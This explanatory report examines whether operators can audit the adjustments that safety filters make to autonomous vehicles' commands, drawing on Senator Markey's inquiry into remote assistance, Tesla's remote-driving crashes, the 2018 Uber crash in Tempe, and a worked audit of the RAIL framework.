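# Auditability of automated control adjustments for operators of autonomous vehicles

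## How driving software changes its own commands, and who oversees it

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle that software drives for all or part of a trip. Several times a second, the software reads the vehicle's cameras and other sensors, estimates the positions of the vehicle and everything near it, and issues a command that sets the steering angle and the amount of braking or acceleration. The driving policy is the component that computes this command. Developers train much of it on recorded or simulated driving because nobody can write rules for every situation on a road.

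Many designs add a safety filter, software that monitors the policy's proposed commands and changes those it classifies as unsafe, for instance by braking harder than the policy proposed or by withholding an acceleration. Each change is a control adjustment, and the policy's original command is the nominal action. Developers now fit parts of the filter to data too, so no engineer chose the exact point at which the car begins to brake. Designers often say that operators, the people responsible for overseeing the vehicle, can audit these adjustments. To do that, an operator must be able to find out what the software changed and why, judge the change, and get it corrected if it was wrong. How plausible this is depends a good deal on how the filter produces an adjustment, and on who the operators are, where they sit and how much time they have.

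### One command on its way to the brakes

In an example with invented numbers, a car is travelling at 30 mph towards a parked van that has begun to pull out. The policy misjudges the van and proposes to speed up gently, at 1 metre per second squared. Before that command reaches the motor and brakes, it passes through the filter, which *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides into three parts. The monitor computes a safety margin, a single number for how far the situation and the proposed command are from danger. The fallback policy supplies a safe command, in this case firm braking at −5 metres per second squared. The intervention rule determines when the fallback command is used and how much weight it gets. Here the margin is below the minimum, so the rule applies and the car slows down instead of speeding up.

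A monitor has to measure more than the current distance to the van. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on such filters in aircraft and other machines, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has hit nothing yet but can no longer brake in time. The tutorial therefore separates the states in which nothing bad has happened from the smaller set in which the controller can still prevent it. A filter has to act before the vehicle leaves the smaller set, so a correct adjustment often comes while the road still looks fine to an observer.

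Much of the filter's appeal is that it does not depend on how the policy works internally. Engineers can verify a comparatively simple filter and then retrain the policy without repeating the verification. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the safety guarantee relies on a mathematical model of the vehicle and no longer holds when the real vehicle differs enough from that model.

### Switching, blending and projection

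Write *a* for the nominal action, *b* for the fallback command and *u* for the command the vehicle executes. Switching hands over completely to the fallback policy unless the margin *m* in situation *s* is above a minimum *m*₀:

*u* = *a* if *m*(*s*, *a*) > *m*₀, otherwise *u* = *b*

The car in the example then brakes at −5. Blending mixes the two commands by a blending weight λ, a number from 0 (all policy) to 1 (all fallback):

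*u* = (1 − λ)*a* + λ*b*

With λ at 0.6 the car brakes at −2.6, a value that neither component proposed. Suppose that braking at −2 or harder avoids the van. A weight of 0.4 gives only −1.4, and the car hits it. Mixing two commands that the vehicle can physically execute always yields another that it can execute, but the mixture is safe only if the weight is high enough. Projection starts instead from the set *C*(*s*) of safe commands and picks the member nearest to the nominal action:

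*u* = the *v* in *C*(*s*) that minimises ‖*v* − *a*‖

The safe command closest to the one requested is −2, the gentlest braking that suffices. Hobbs and colleagues make staying close to the requested command a filter's second aim, after safety. This often requires the on-board computer to solve an optimisation problem again at every step.

So the same van and the same mistaken proposal lead to −5, −2.6 or −2, depending on the rule, and all three avoid the collision. A passenger and the driver behind would notice the difference. Someone judging afterwards whether the car braked too hard cannot tell from the video alone. They also need to know which rule was in force and, under blending, what the weight was.

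### What developers fit to data

Each part of the filter can contain parameters fitted to data. These parameters affect when the filter acts if they are in the monitor, what it does if they are in the fallback policy, and how strongly it intervenes if they are in the intervention rule. An adjustment that depends on any of them is a learned safety response.

One reason to learn the intervention rule is that switching filters make the policy harder to train. Cao and colleagues explain that once such a filter triggers, the executed command no longer depends on the policy's proposal, so training provides little information about how to avoid triggering the filter again. Several bad proposals also lead to the same executed command, so the learning algorithm cannot rank them. Because blending keeps part of the proposal in the command, the training signal can still reach the policy.

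In AutoSafe, the system that Cao and colleagues built on this idea, the weight rises with risk. The formula that guides the design takes the average margin of the commands the policy is likely to propose in a given situation and subtracts a cushion for their spread. If the result is zero or above, the policy drives alone. If it is negative, the formula gives the smallest weight that keeps the chance of an unsafe command below a chosen tolerance, approximating the change in margin between the two commands as linear. A higher value of a learnable "sharpness" parameter makes the intervention start later and rise more steeply. Blending also reduces the random variation that a learning policy adds to its commands to explore. At a weight of 0.6, the variance falls to 16 per cent of its original value.

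Tests on simulated control tasks and on a physical cart-pole, a small cart that has to keep a pole upright, show that a learned weight can work, but not how well it would work in traffic. The design still makes oversight difficult, because after retraining the same car may brake earlier or later for the same van without any engineer having decided that it should.

### Who the operators are

The word "operator" covers people in very different roles. Companies divide the work differently, and one person may fill more than one role.

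| Operator | What they see | What they can change | Time they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The road, from inside the vehicle | Steering, brakes and accelerator, by taking over | About a second in an emergency |
| Remote assistant | Camera and sensor views, sometimes the vehicle's own plan | The plan, through advice that the software may reject | Seconds, often with the vehicle at a standstill |
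| Remote driver | Video and vehicle data over a network | Steering and speed, within limits | About a second, less the delay of the link |
| Fleet supervisor | The state of many vehicles, requests and connections | How many vehicles run and who handles their requests | Minutes or longer |
| Incident reviewer | Logs and recordings, after the event | Procedures, training and later software | Days or weeks |

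Suppose a vehicle's control loop runs ten times a second and the vehicle executes a new command each time. An attentive driver needs about a second to notice a hazard and reach the brake, and the vehicle executes ten commands in that time. A remote assistant who takes three seconds to answer is thirty commands behind. Nobody can approve adjustments one at a time at that pace, but a person can interrupt a run of them or examine them later.

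Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times over the radio for the student to recover. During the third call, a filter named Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System) rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had little time and could intervene only by radio, and some of the operators in the table are not much better able to intervene.

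### Advising the vehicle and driving it

The fullest public account of the remote roles comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 3 February 2026 he asked seven companies 14 questions. Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all replied by letter between 17 February and 26 March.

Six of the seven companies say that remote staff advise and the vehicle drives. In a typical sequence from Motional's letter, the vehicle meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends a request with a proposed plan. A remote agent, who can see the exterior camera and sensor views but not the cabin, approves the plan or suggests another path. The software then checks the road again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it can do so safely. At Zoox, the agent's display also shows the vehicle's intended actions. If no answer comes,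 Aurora's trucks must handle the situation themselves, for example by pulling off the motorway.

Waymo's remote agents respond to requests from vehicles and do not monitor them. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. Waymo told Markey that agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves its question before the agent replies. Waymo also says these requests play no part in real-time collision avoidance. Because that is when safety filters act, a remote assistant could work a whole shift without encountering a control adjustment.

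Tesla is the exception because its remote operators can not only advise the car but also drive it as a last resort. Tesla wrote in its letter that they may take control only at 2 mph or less and drive no faster than 10 mph; in another answer, it says that direct input begins only from a standstill. Waymo has a much more limited tool that lets a specialist in the United States prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

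Network delay adds to a remote driver's reaction time. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), its report on the replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla, the only company whose remote staff drive the cars, gave no figure for its delay. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from vehicle to agent and 80 back, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Delay matters less when staff only give advice, because the software keeps driving, but Markey's office found no research or federal standard on how much delay is too much.

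Advice from remote staff can still change what a vehicle does on the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office takes the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. This is one incident, and the report leaves open whether the assistant had an outdated picture or made a mistake. Outsiders also cannot judge how much weight to give it, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material to judging its system. Motional said that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now, which shows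 what the agents help with but not how often. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to investigate, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he is preparing legislation.

The letters give less detail about fleet supervisors and incident reviewers. Zoox tracks its agents' workload in real time and reduces the number of available robotaxis when the load gets too high, but this decision concerns the fleet rather than any single command. For reviewers, Tesla logs all remote actions and audits selected sessions every week. May Mobility records each agent's proposals in the vehicle's log and also records the agents' screens. The companies were answering Markey's question about how they log remote assistance, and the letters don't specify whether a reviewer can also look up what a safety filter did to a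 command.

### Crashes under remote driving

By July 2026 Tesla had reported three crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving one of its robotaxis. Electrek (2026) describes the first two from crash narratives that Tesla kept redacted until May 2026. In July 2025 the safety monitor, the Tesla employee in the car, asked for support because the software would not proceed. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing an injury that did not require hospitalisation. In January 2026 a safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both crashes happened in Austin, with the safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers on board, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In the third crash,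 the car hit a stump in Houston. ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* notes that Tesla, for the first time in 22 reports, entered the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)". The number of such crashes appears to have risen since. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a November newsletter post by the pseudonymous Motorhead (2026), counts five interventions by remote operators in NHTSA's latest crash reports, which may include these three.

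Crash reports alone do not give a crash rate for remote interventions, because Tesla does not publish how many interventions there are. Comparing remote operators with ordinary driving would also be unfair, since they take over where the software has already got stuck. But the crashes are a reason not to assume that every takeover, in which a human replaces the vehicle's command with their own, is a correction. In Austin, the car hit the fence even though a person in the car and a remote operator were both involved.

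A filter could in principle check the human's commands as well. Hobbs and colleagues allow the proposed command to come from a human operator, and in the F-16 the filter overrode the controls with a pilot in the seat. Tesla says it accepts remote input only within a "safety envelope". Its examples include limits on speed and acceleration and checks of the connection and the vehicle's systems, but not obstacle detection.

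## What it takes for an adjustment to be auditable

Tesla's weekly audits cover what its remote staff did. Auditing a safety filter's actions is harder because the reviewer also has to find out why the software acted. A vehicle can supply plenty of information without showing the reason. Five terms describe what it may supply: transparency, interpretability, explanation, traceability and auditability. People often use these terms loosely, but a system can have one of these properties without another.

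### Five terms and how they come apart

A system is transparent when a person can get information about what it is doing and why. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) found no single definition of transparency in the literature. Their paper, *IEEE P7001*, describes a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE and the demanding definition written for it, which requires the information to be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and meaningful to the person who receives it.

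The timing of an explanation also matters. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley writes that the displays that best support situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, show the present and the near future. Explainable AI, in her account, mostly covers past events and helps people build a mental model of the system. Slides from the National Academies, the US science advisory body, make the same distinction and place transparency inside the operator's interface. An explanation that arrives after the car has braked may help a safety driver on the next trip, but it comes too late to help on the current one.

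A component is interpretable if a person can inspect it and follow how its inputs lead to its output. For example, a rule that picks the gentlest braking that avoids a collision is interpretable to anyone who knows how the software determines whether braking will avoid one. An explanation is a statement, possibly false, about why a particular adjustment happened. It is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the adjustment.

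An adjustment is traceable if someone can follow it back through the recorded inputs, software version and parameters. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI agents, compares several official definitions of traceability. An international standard for software life cycles defines it as the degree to which relationships can be established between things such as requirements and tests. A technical report on configuration management adds the degree to which each element establishes its reason for existing. The paper argues that these definitions move towards justification, but that none of the instruments it examined determines whether a justification is good.

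An adjustment is auditable when a given person can reconstruct it, judge it against a standard and have it corrected. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) proposes a closely related idea, reviewability, for automated decisions in general. It calls for records of organisational as well as technical steps, so that people can review the whole process along with single decisions. For a safety filter, these records would include who approved a retrained version and based on which tests.

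The cases below, all invented, separate each pair of terms.

| Present | Absent | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Transparency | The filter is one line of arithmetic, which the company does not show to its remote assistants |
| Explanation | Interpretability | A second program attaches the message "van ahead" to the output of a neural network that nobody can follow |
| Transparency | Explanation | A screen shows the safety margin falling as a van pulls out, and the driver has to infer the cause |
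| Transparency | Traceability | A screen shows live reasons, and the vehicle stores none of them |
| Transparency | Auditability | A passenger sees why the car braked and has no way to get anything changed |
| Interpretability | Traceability | Engineers can read the rule, but the vehicle did not record which threshold was in force that day |
| Traceability | Explanation | The log holds every input and parameter, and nobody has worked out what they amount to |
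| Auditability | Interpretability | A reviewer reruns a neural filter on altered recordings, shows that it braked for a shadow, and has it retrained |
| Explanation | Auditability | A voice announces "braking for van", and nobody can check whether that was the cause |
| Traceability | Auditability | An engineer can follow the braking back to the training data, but no standard says how hard is too hard |

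The shadow case matters for learned filters because a reviewer can sometimes audit a component they cannot read, if they can run it again.

### For whom, about what, and by when

When the van pulled out, the car blended two commands. If the log holds both commands, the blending weight, the executed command, the sensor data and the software version, an engineer with a week can check the arithmetic, load the same version and rerun the scenario with the van half a metre further away.

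A claim that an adjustment is auditable is incomplete unless it specifies who will audit it, what question they need to answer and how long they have. A remote assistant, unlike the engineer, needs to know whether the stopped car can safely go on, and has perhaps five seconds to answer. At ten commands a second, the last five seconds fill fifty lines of the log, which is too much to read in that time. A regulator who wants to know whether the whole fleet brakes too hard for vans can't find out from one car's log, however much time they have.

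Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, turn the deadline into something measurable. Their subject is software that defends computer networks, but they borrow their framework from the governance of autonomous vehicles. They write the probability of human intervention as

*P*(*s*, *t*) = Pr[qualified override within *τ*, given *s* and *t*]

where *s* is the system's current level of autonomy, *t* is the time and *τ* is the deadline. A company would estimate it from records of how fast staff acknowledged alerts, tests of the override channels and proof that someone was on call. In their example audits, human oversight passes only if the 95th percentile of override times falls within the deadline. Another check requires at least 95 per cent of the necessary records to be available when an incident occurs. Both thresholds are adjustable defaults, and the authors tried them on imagined scenarios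 only.

Kang and colleagues also insist that a dashboard counts as oversight only if a qualified person can both understand the action and override it in time, but their formula covers only the override. A remote assistant who rejected every plan within two seconds would score perfectly on speed even if they understood none of the plans.

The IEEE standard deals with the question of "for whom" by setting separate requirements for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE (2022) published the final version as IEEE 7001-2021. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, it has five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. The levels for two of the groups, as Winfield and colleagues abridge them for robots from the draft, look like this:

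| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the scene around an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's previous action on request | A log in a standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
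| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions, also in the log |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels build on one another, but a designer can pick among the users' levels, so a robot may offer the simulation and no manual. Remote assistants fit awkwardly into this scheme because the draft lists operators among the people who apply the standard, while its worked example of a hospital cleaning robot counts the staff who run the machine as "users". None of the levels in the table sets a deadline or requires that the person be able to recognise a bad decision or get it changed, so a vehicle could reach the top level for investigators and still not be auditable in the full sense.

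A system can comply with the draft by reaching level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a user manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want companies to report the level for each group.

### Five premises

The designers' claim usually starts from the fact that the software logs its adjustments and that people can interpret them. To get from there to "operators can audit them", the argument needs five premises:

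1. The vehicle records the adjustment, and the operator can obtain the record.
2. The stated reason is the real one.
3. The operator can understand it in the time available.
4. The operator can tell a wrong adjustment from a right one.
5. What the operator finds leads to a correction.

Logging supports the first half of premise 1. Interpretability helps people find the true reason for an adjustment and understand it, at least if they have the training. Neither helps with judgement or correction. The argument needs all five premises, so moderate weaknesses compound. If each premise held in nine out of ten of the cases that had passed the ones before it, the operator could audit only about 59 per cent of adjustments.

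The premise about the record would be false if an adjustment were missing from the log, if the log omitted the blending weight, or if the company refused to hand the log over. Withheld commands are the easiest to miss, because a recorder that stores only what the vehicle executed will have no entry for braking that the filter held back.

Testing whether a stated reason is the true one takes an experiment. If the explanation is "braking for the van", an engineer can delete the van from the recorded scene and run the software again. If the car brakes just as hard, that counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because a cyclist behind the van might have been enough to trigger the braking alone. So the engineer also has to delete the cyclist, and then both. Winfield and colleagues report that members of the IEEE working group disagreed over whether a log should come with an explanation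 at all, since the explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can add errors or bias.

A fair test of whether operators can understand an explanation in time is to show it to them under the deadline they would really face and have them predict what the vehicle will do next. If they predict no better than colleagues who saw no explanation, the premise that they can understand it in time fails for those operators. Asking them whether the explanation was clear is not enough, because people can find a message clear and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

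Testing reviewers' judgement requires a different test, in which they see a mix of correct adjustments and ones known to be wrong. If they approve both kinds equally often, they can't tell them apart. Someone must first define what counts as a correct adjustment. In the van example, braking at −2 and braking at −5 both avoid the collision. Unless a rule limits extra braking, there is no basis for calling a reviewer's verdict on the −5 wrong.

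The premise about correction fails if later versions repeat a fault that operators have reported. A safety driver corrects a fault by taking over within a second or so, while an incident reviewer needs the software changed, which may require approval from people the reviewer has never met.

### A neural filter with every number logged

Suppose that a neural network decides how hard to brake, and that the vehicle stores all 10,000 of the network's internal values at every step. Five seconds of driving produce 500,000 numbers. In one sense this record contains the real reason for the braking, since the numbers are the computation that led to it. But none of them is labelled with anything like "van". Winfield and colleagues ask whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand how the whole behaves, and they leave the question open.

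Whether this adjustment can be audited depends on who is asking, what they want to know and how soon they need the answer. A remote assistant can't audit it, but an engineer with the inputs, the exact software version and a few days can answer some questions about it. The engineer can remove the van, move it or change its speed to find out what the braking depended on in that scene. Altering a single scene won't show whether the filter handles vans well in general.

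### A readable rule that changed overnight

A filter that anyone can read might compute a margin as the gap to the vehicle ahead minus a weight times the closing speed, and brake when the margin drops below 5 metres. On Monday the weight is 1.5 seconds. With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the margin is 8 metres and the car does not brake. Overnight the company retrains the filter on new data, and the weight becomes 2 seconds. On Tuesday the same situation gives a margin of 4 metres, so the car brakes.

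The rule is still readable on Tuesday, but a reviewer who uses it then to examine Monday's drive will calculate a margin of 4, conclude that the car should have braked, and perhaps look for a fault in the brakes. If the vehicle did not store the weight, the premise about the record is false. The reviewer's explanation is also false, even though the whole rule is readable. Kang and colleagues would prevent this by tying each executed command to the versions of the model and policy that produced it.

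Storing the weight lets the reviewer reconstruct both days, but not judge whether 2 is a better weight than 1.5. For that they need the training data, the test results and the name of whoever approved the change, which are the kinds of records that reviewability calls for. The change is also a problem for the safety driver, who learned on Monday how the car behaves. According to the National Academies slides, training operators once is not enough.

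### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own driving software, and an Uber safety driver was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

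The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it never correctly predicted her path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around her. With 1.2 seconds left, that plan no longer worked, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared.

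Uber's design treated this as an emergency, and in an emergency the software held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and calculate another path, and the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. The operator received no alert when the suppression began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during that second. The suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for full braking to prevent the crash. The design did not allow full braking just to make a crash less severe, so the software sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

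Holding back a command is a control adjustment, and this one followed a fixed one-second rule, which should make it easier to audit than a learned filter. All five premises largely held for the investigators. Uber gave them the data and, at their request, a playback of the events. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the exact software version, 2018.071.3p1, and lists an Uber executive and a Volvo director as members of the group that examined the automation. But because of a slight communication delay, the investigators could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had started before the operator took control.

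The car slowed from 43.8 to 40.5 mph between 1.5 and 0.2 seconds before impact because, as NTSB notes, it had begun to decelerate for a planned right turn at the next junction. On a speed chart, the slowdown looks like a response to the woman. The investigators could identify the true reason because the record included the software's plans as well as the car's movements.

The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining the suppression with a design that would not brake hard just to lessen an impact, and concluded that this limit on braking had increased the risk of testing on public roads. The board adopted its report 20 months after the crash.

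By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had already shortened and then removed the suppression, and the software could brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45. It also ran a simulation in which the newer software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. That version also classified her as a pedestrian much earlier, so the simulation doesn't show what removing the suppression alone would have achieved.

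The operator could not audit any of this as it happened. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. But that operator would have been reacting to a woman in the road, and could have prevented the crash without learning that the software was about to suppress its own braking. An alert at the start of the suppression would have come 1.2 seconds before impact, barely enough time to reach the brake.

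## A worked audit of one learned safety response

Unlike Uber's one-second pause, the responses of RAIL, an experimental safety layer for autonomous vehicles, depend partly on learned parameters. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) promises "transparent control adjustments that operators can audit". RAIL is a good test case because the paper also gives most of the formulas needed to check that claim.

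RAIL is designed for rare hazards and for attacks on a car's electronics or sensors, and has been tested in simulation. Ten times a second, the driving policy proposes a command and RAIL computes a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the car executes the proposed command. If it is higher, RAIL picks one of several shields, each of which alters the command differently, and blends the shield's version with the policy's. A human can override the result at any time.

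### Three cues and a risk score

The risk score combines three cues, each a number from 0 to 1. The path-mismatch cue compares the curve the car should be following with the curve it is driving. RAIL divides the difference in curvature by the largest feasible curvature and passes the result through a logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A steering fault or an attacker injecting steering commands should raise this cue.

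The time-to-collision cue depends on the distance *d* to the most threatening object and the closing speed *v*:

*r* = exp(−*d* / (*Tv*))

It approaches 1 as contact becomes imminent. *T* is a time scale whose value Wasif and colleagues do not give.

The third cue concerns LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. RAIL compares the current readings of 72 beams with those in clean data, adjusts for the beams' normal variation, and passes the result through another logistic function. The cue should rise when someone fakes an obstacle, hides one or blinds the sensor.

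With a weight *w* for each cue, the score is

*R* = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*r*₁)(1 − *w*₂*r*₂)(1 − *w*₃*r*₃)

The published weights are 0.3 for path mismatch, 0.4 for time to collision and 0.3 for LiDAR, and the threshold is 0.3.

Suppose the van is pulling out again, 5.5 metres ahead, and the car is closing at 5 metres per second. The time to collision is then 1.1 seconds. With an invented time scale of 5 seconds, the time-to-collision cue is 0.8. Suppose also that the other cues are 0.5 and 0.1.

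| Cue | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path mismatch | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Time to collision | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Unusual LiDAR readings | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The score is 1 − 0.85 × 0.68 × 0.97, or about 0.44, so RAIL intervenes. It also records time to collision as the "dominant cue" because that cue has the largest weighted value.

An engineer can test that label by removing one cue at a time. Removing time to collision lowers the score to 0.18, and RAIL leaves the command unchanged, whereas RAIL still intervenes when path mismatch is removed because the score drops only to 0.34. The label therefore correctly identifies what triggered the intervention in this step.

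A score of 0.44 does not mean a 44 per cent chance of danger, although Wasif and colleagues describe the formula as the probability that at least one cue indicates danger. With these weights, the score cannot exceed 0.71 even with all three cues at their maximum, and the paper reports no test of whether scores match actual rates of danger. With the same weights, multiplying can never give a higher score than adding, and in the example the weighted values add up to 0.50. This contradicts the paper's claim that multiplying avoids the underestimation of risk that comes with adding.

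The dominant cue can also mislead when the sensors are under attack. Time to collision has the largest weight, so it is always the dominant cue once its value exceeds 0.75, even if the LiDAR cue is at its maximum. One simulated attack plants a phantom obstacle 4 metres ahead. At the same closing speed and time scale, the time-to-collision cue would be about 0.85, or 0.34 after weighting, while the LiDAR cue could contribute at most 0.30. RAIL would therefore record time to collision as dominant when nothing was in the road. An operator who saw only that label would miss the unusual LiDAR readings, which a reviewer could see by looking at all three cues.

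### Which shield RAIL picks

The calculation so far explains why RAIL intervened, but not why the car braked instead of, say, changing its steering. Wasif and colleagues give three examples of shields: a steering guard, a brake bias and a speed cap. A contextual bandit chooses among them. This learning method picks an option to suit the current situation and learns only from that option's result.

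Each shield *k* has three learned coefficients, one per cue. RAIL multiplies each cue by its coefficient and adds up the results to get the shield's score *z*ₖ. It then draws a shield at random with probabilities given by a softmax, a formula that favours high scores without ruling out low ones:

*P*(*k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The learned coefficients are not in the paper, so the ones in this table are invented. The cues are still 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1.

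| Shield | Coefficients for path mismatch, time to collision and LiDAR | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering guard | 2, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 30.6% |
| Brake bias | 0, 2, 0 | 1.6 | 55.7% |
| Speed cap | 0, 0, 2 | 0.2 | 13.7% |

The brake bias is the most likely choice, but RAIL picks another shield 44 per cent of the time. It could pick the steering guard while the policy itself is braking. The dominant cue is time to collision, so a display that combined the cue with the car's action would then show "braked because of time to collision". That would be a false account of the control adjustment, because RAIL changed the steering and the policy did the braking.

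Chance may play a smaller role as training proceeds, because Wasif and colleagues gradually lower the "temperature", which makes the draw less random, although their printed formula leaves it out. Dividing the scores in the table by a temperature of 0.5 raises the brake bias's chance of selection to 73 per cent, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it above 99 per cent. But the shield can fail to match the dominant cue even without randomness, because RAIL uses weighted cues to identify the dominant one and unweighted cues to score the shields. If path mismatch rises to 0.9, time to collision is still dominant, at 0.32 against 0.27. The steering guard scores 1.8 and the brake bias 1.6, however, so a selector that always took the highest score would choose the steering guard.

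The explanation can be wrong even when RAIL does choose to brake. Suppose training has given the brake bias coefficients of 4, 0.5 and 0 and left the other shields unchanged. With the original cues, the probability of selecting the brake bias is 74 per cent. Setting the path mismatch cue to zero cuts that to 40 per cent. Setting the time to collision cue to zero instead would cut it only to 65 per cent, if the selector still had to choose. The dominant cue, time to collision, would then explain only why RAIL intervened, and an accurate explanation would also have to include path mismatch as the main reason it chose braking.

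Wasif and colleagues write that RAIL modifies "only the risky channel", meaning that a steering problem, for example, leads to a steering correction. The selection formula does not guarantee this match, which depends on the coefficients learned in training.

### How hard the car brakes

RAIL uses the blending formula given earlier, but replaces the fallback command with the shield's command, which the shield produces by transforming the nominal action. Wasif and colleagues write that RAIL smooths the risk score, computes a blending weight that grows with risk, and uses a limiter to keep the weight from changing too fast. They call the weight "learned" in their abstract but do not give the formula for computing it from the score.

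Many formulas would fit that description. The three below are invented, and in each the weight grows with risk. Suppose the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and the shield outputs −4, the strongest braking allowed in the simulations. If the weight equals the score of 0.44, the car brakes at 1.2 metres per second squared. If the weight rises from zero at the threshold to 1 at a score of 1, it is 0.20 here, and the car keeps its speed. If the weight rises from zero at the threshold to 1 at a score of 0.71, the highest possible, it is 0.34, and the car brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared.

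RAIL records the blending weight, so a reviewer can see that it was, for instance, 0.34 and check that the executed command follows from it. But the reviewer can't tell from the paper whether 0.34 was the right weight for a score of 0.44. If a programming error halved every weight, the blending arithmetic in the log would still be correct.

Smoothing raises a similar problem. Suppose each new score counts for 30 per cent of the smoothed value, another invented figure, and the raw score jumps from 0.10 to 0.44 and stays there. The smoothed score is then 0.20 at the first step, 0.27 at the second and 0.32 at the third. RAIL intervenes at once if it compares the raw score with the threshold, but 0.2 seconds later if it compares the smoothed score. Wasif and colleagues don't specify which one it uses, so a reviewer who found such a delay could not tell whether it was a fault.

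### What the log contains

Most of what a reviewer would want to know about a single step is in the log:

| Recorded | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The car's situation before and after the step | Examine the scene as the software represented it |
| The nominal action, the shield's command and the executed command | Measure what RAIL changed |
| The three cues, the risk score and the dominant cue | Recompute the score and test the label |
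| The chosen shield and the scores of all shields | See how close the choice was |
| The blending weight | Check the blending arithmetic |
| Whether a human took over soon afterwards | Find adjustments that someone may have rejected |

A reviewer could use this record to find even an acceleration that RAIL had cancelled. But Wasif and colleagues describe the log in two ways. In one passage, RAIL logs the active shield, the blending weight and the shields' scores "at every step". In another, it logs the shield, the weight and the outcome only when the risk score exceeds the threshold. In both descriptions, RAIL logs the cues and the risk score at every step, so a reviewer could still look for moments when it should have intervened and did not.

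The listed fields do not include the shields' coefficients, the temperature, the cue weights or the software version, though some of these could be among the "flags", which are only partly specified. The missing coefficients are a particular problem because RAIL keeps adjusting them as it drives. Without them, a reviewer can see that the brake bias scored 2.4 but not how much each cue contributed. A reviewer can sometimes recover them from the log. Each score is the sum of three cues, each multiplied by its own coefficient, so three steps with sufficiently different cues are enough to solve for a shield's coefficients, provided they did not change between those steps. RAIL updates only the shield it has just used, so this method works best for shields that were not in use, which are usually not the ones under investigation.

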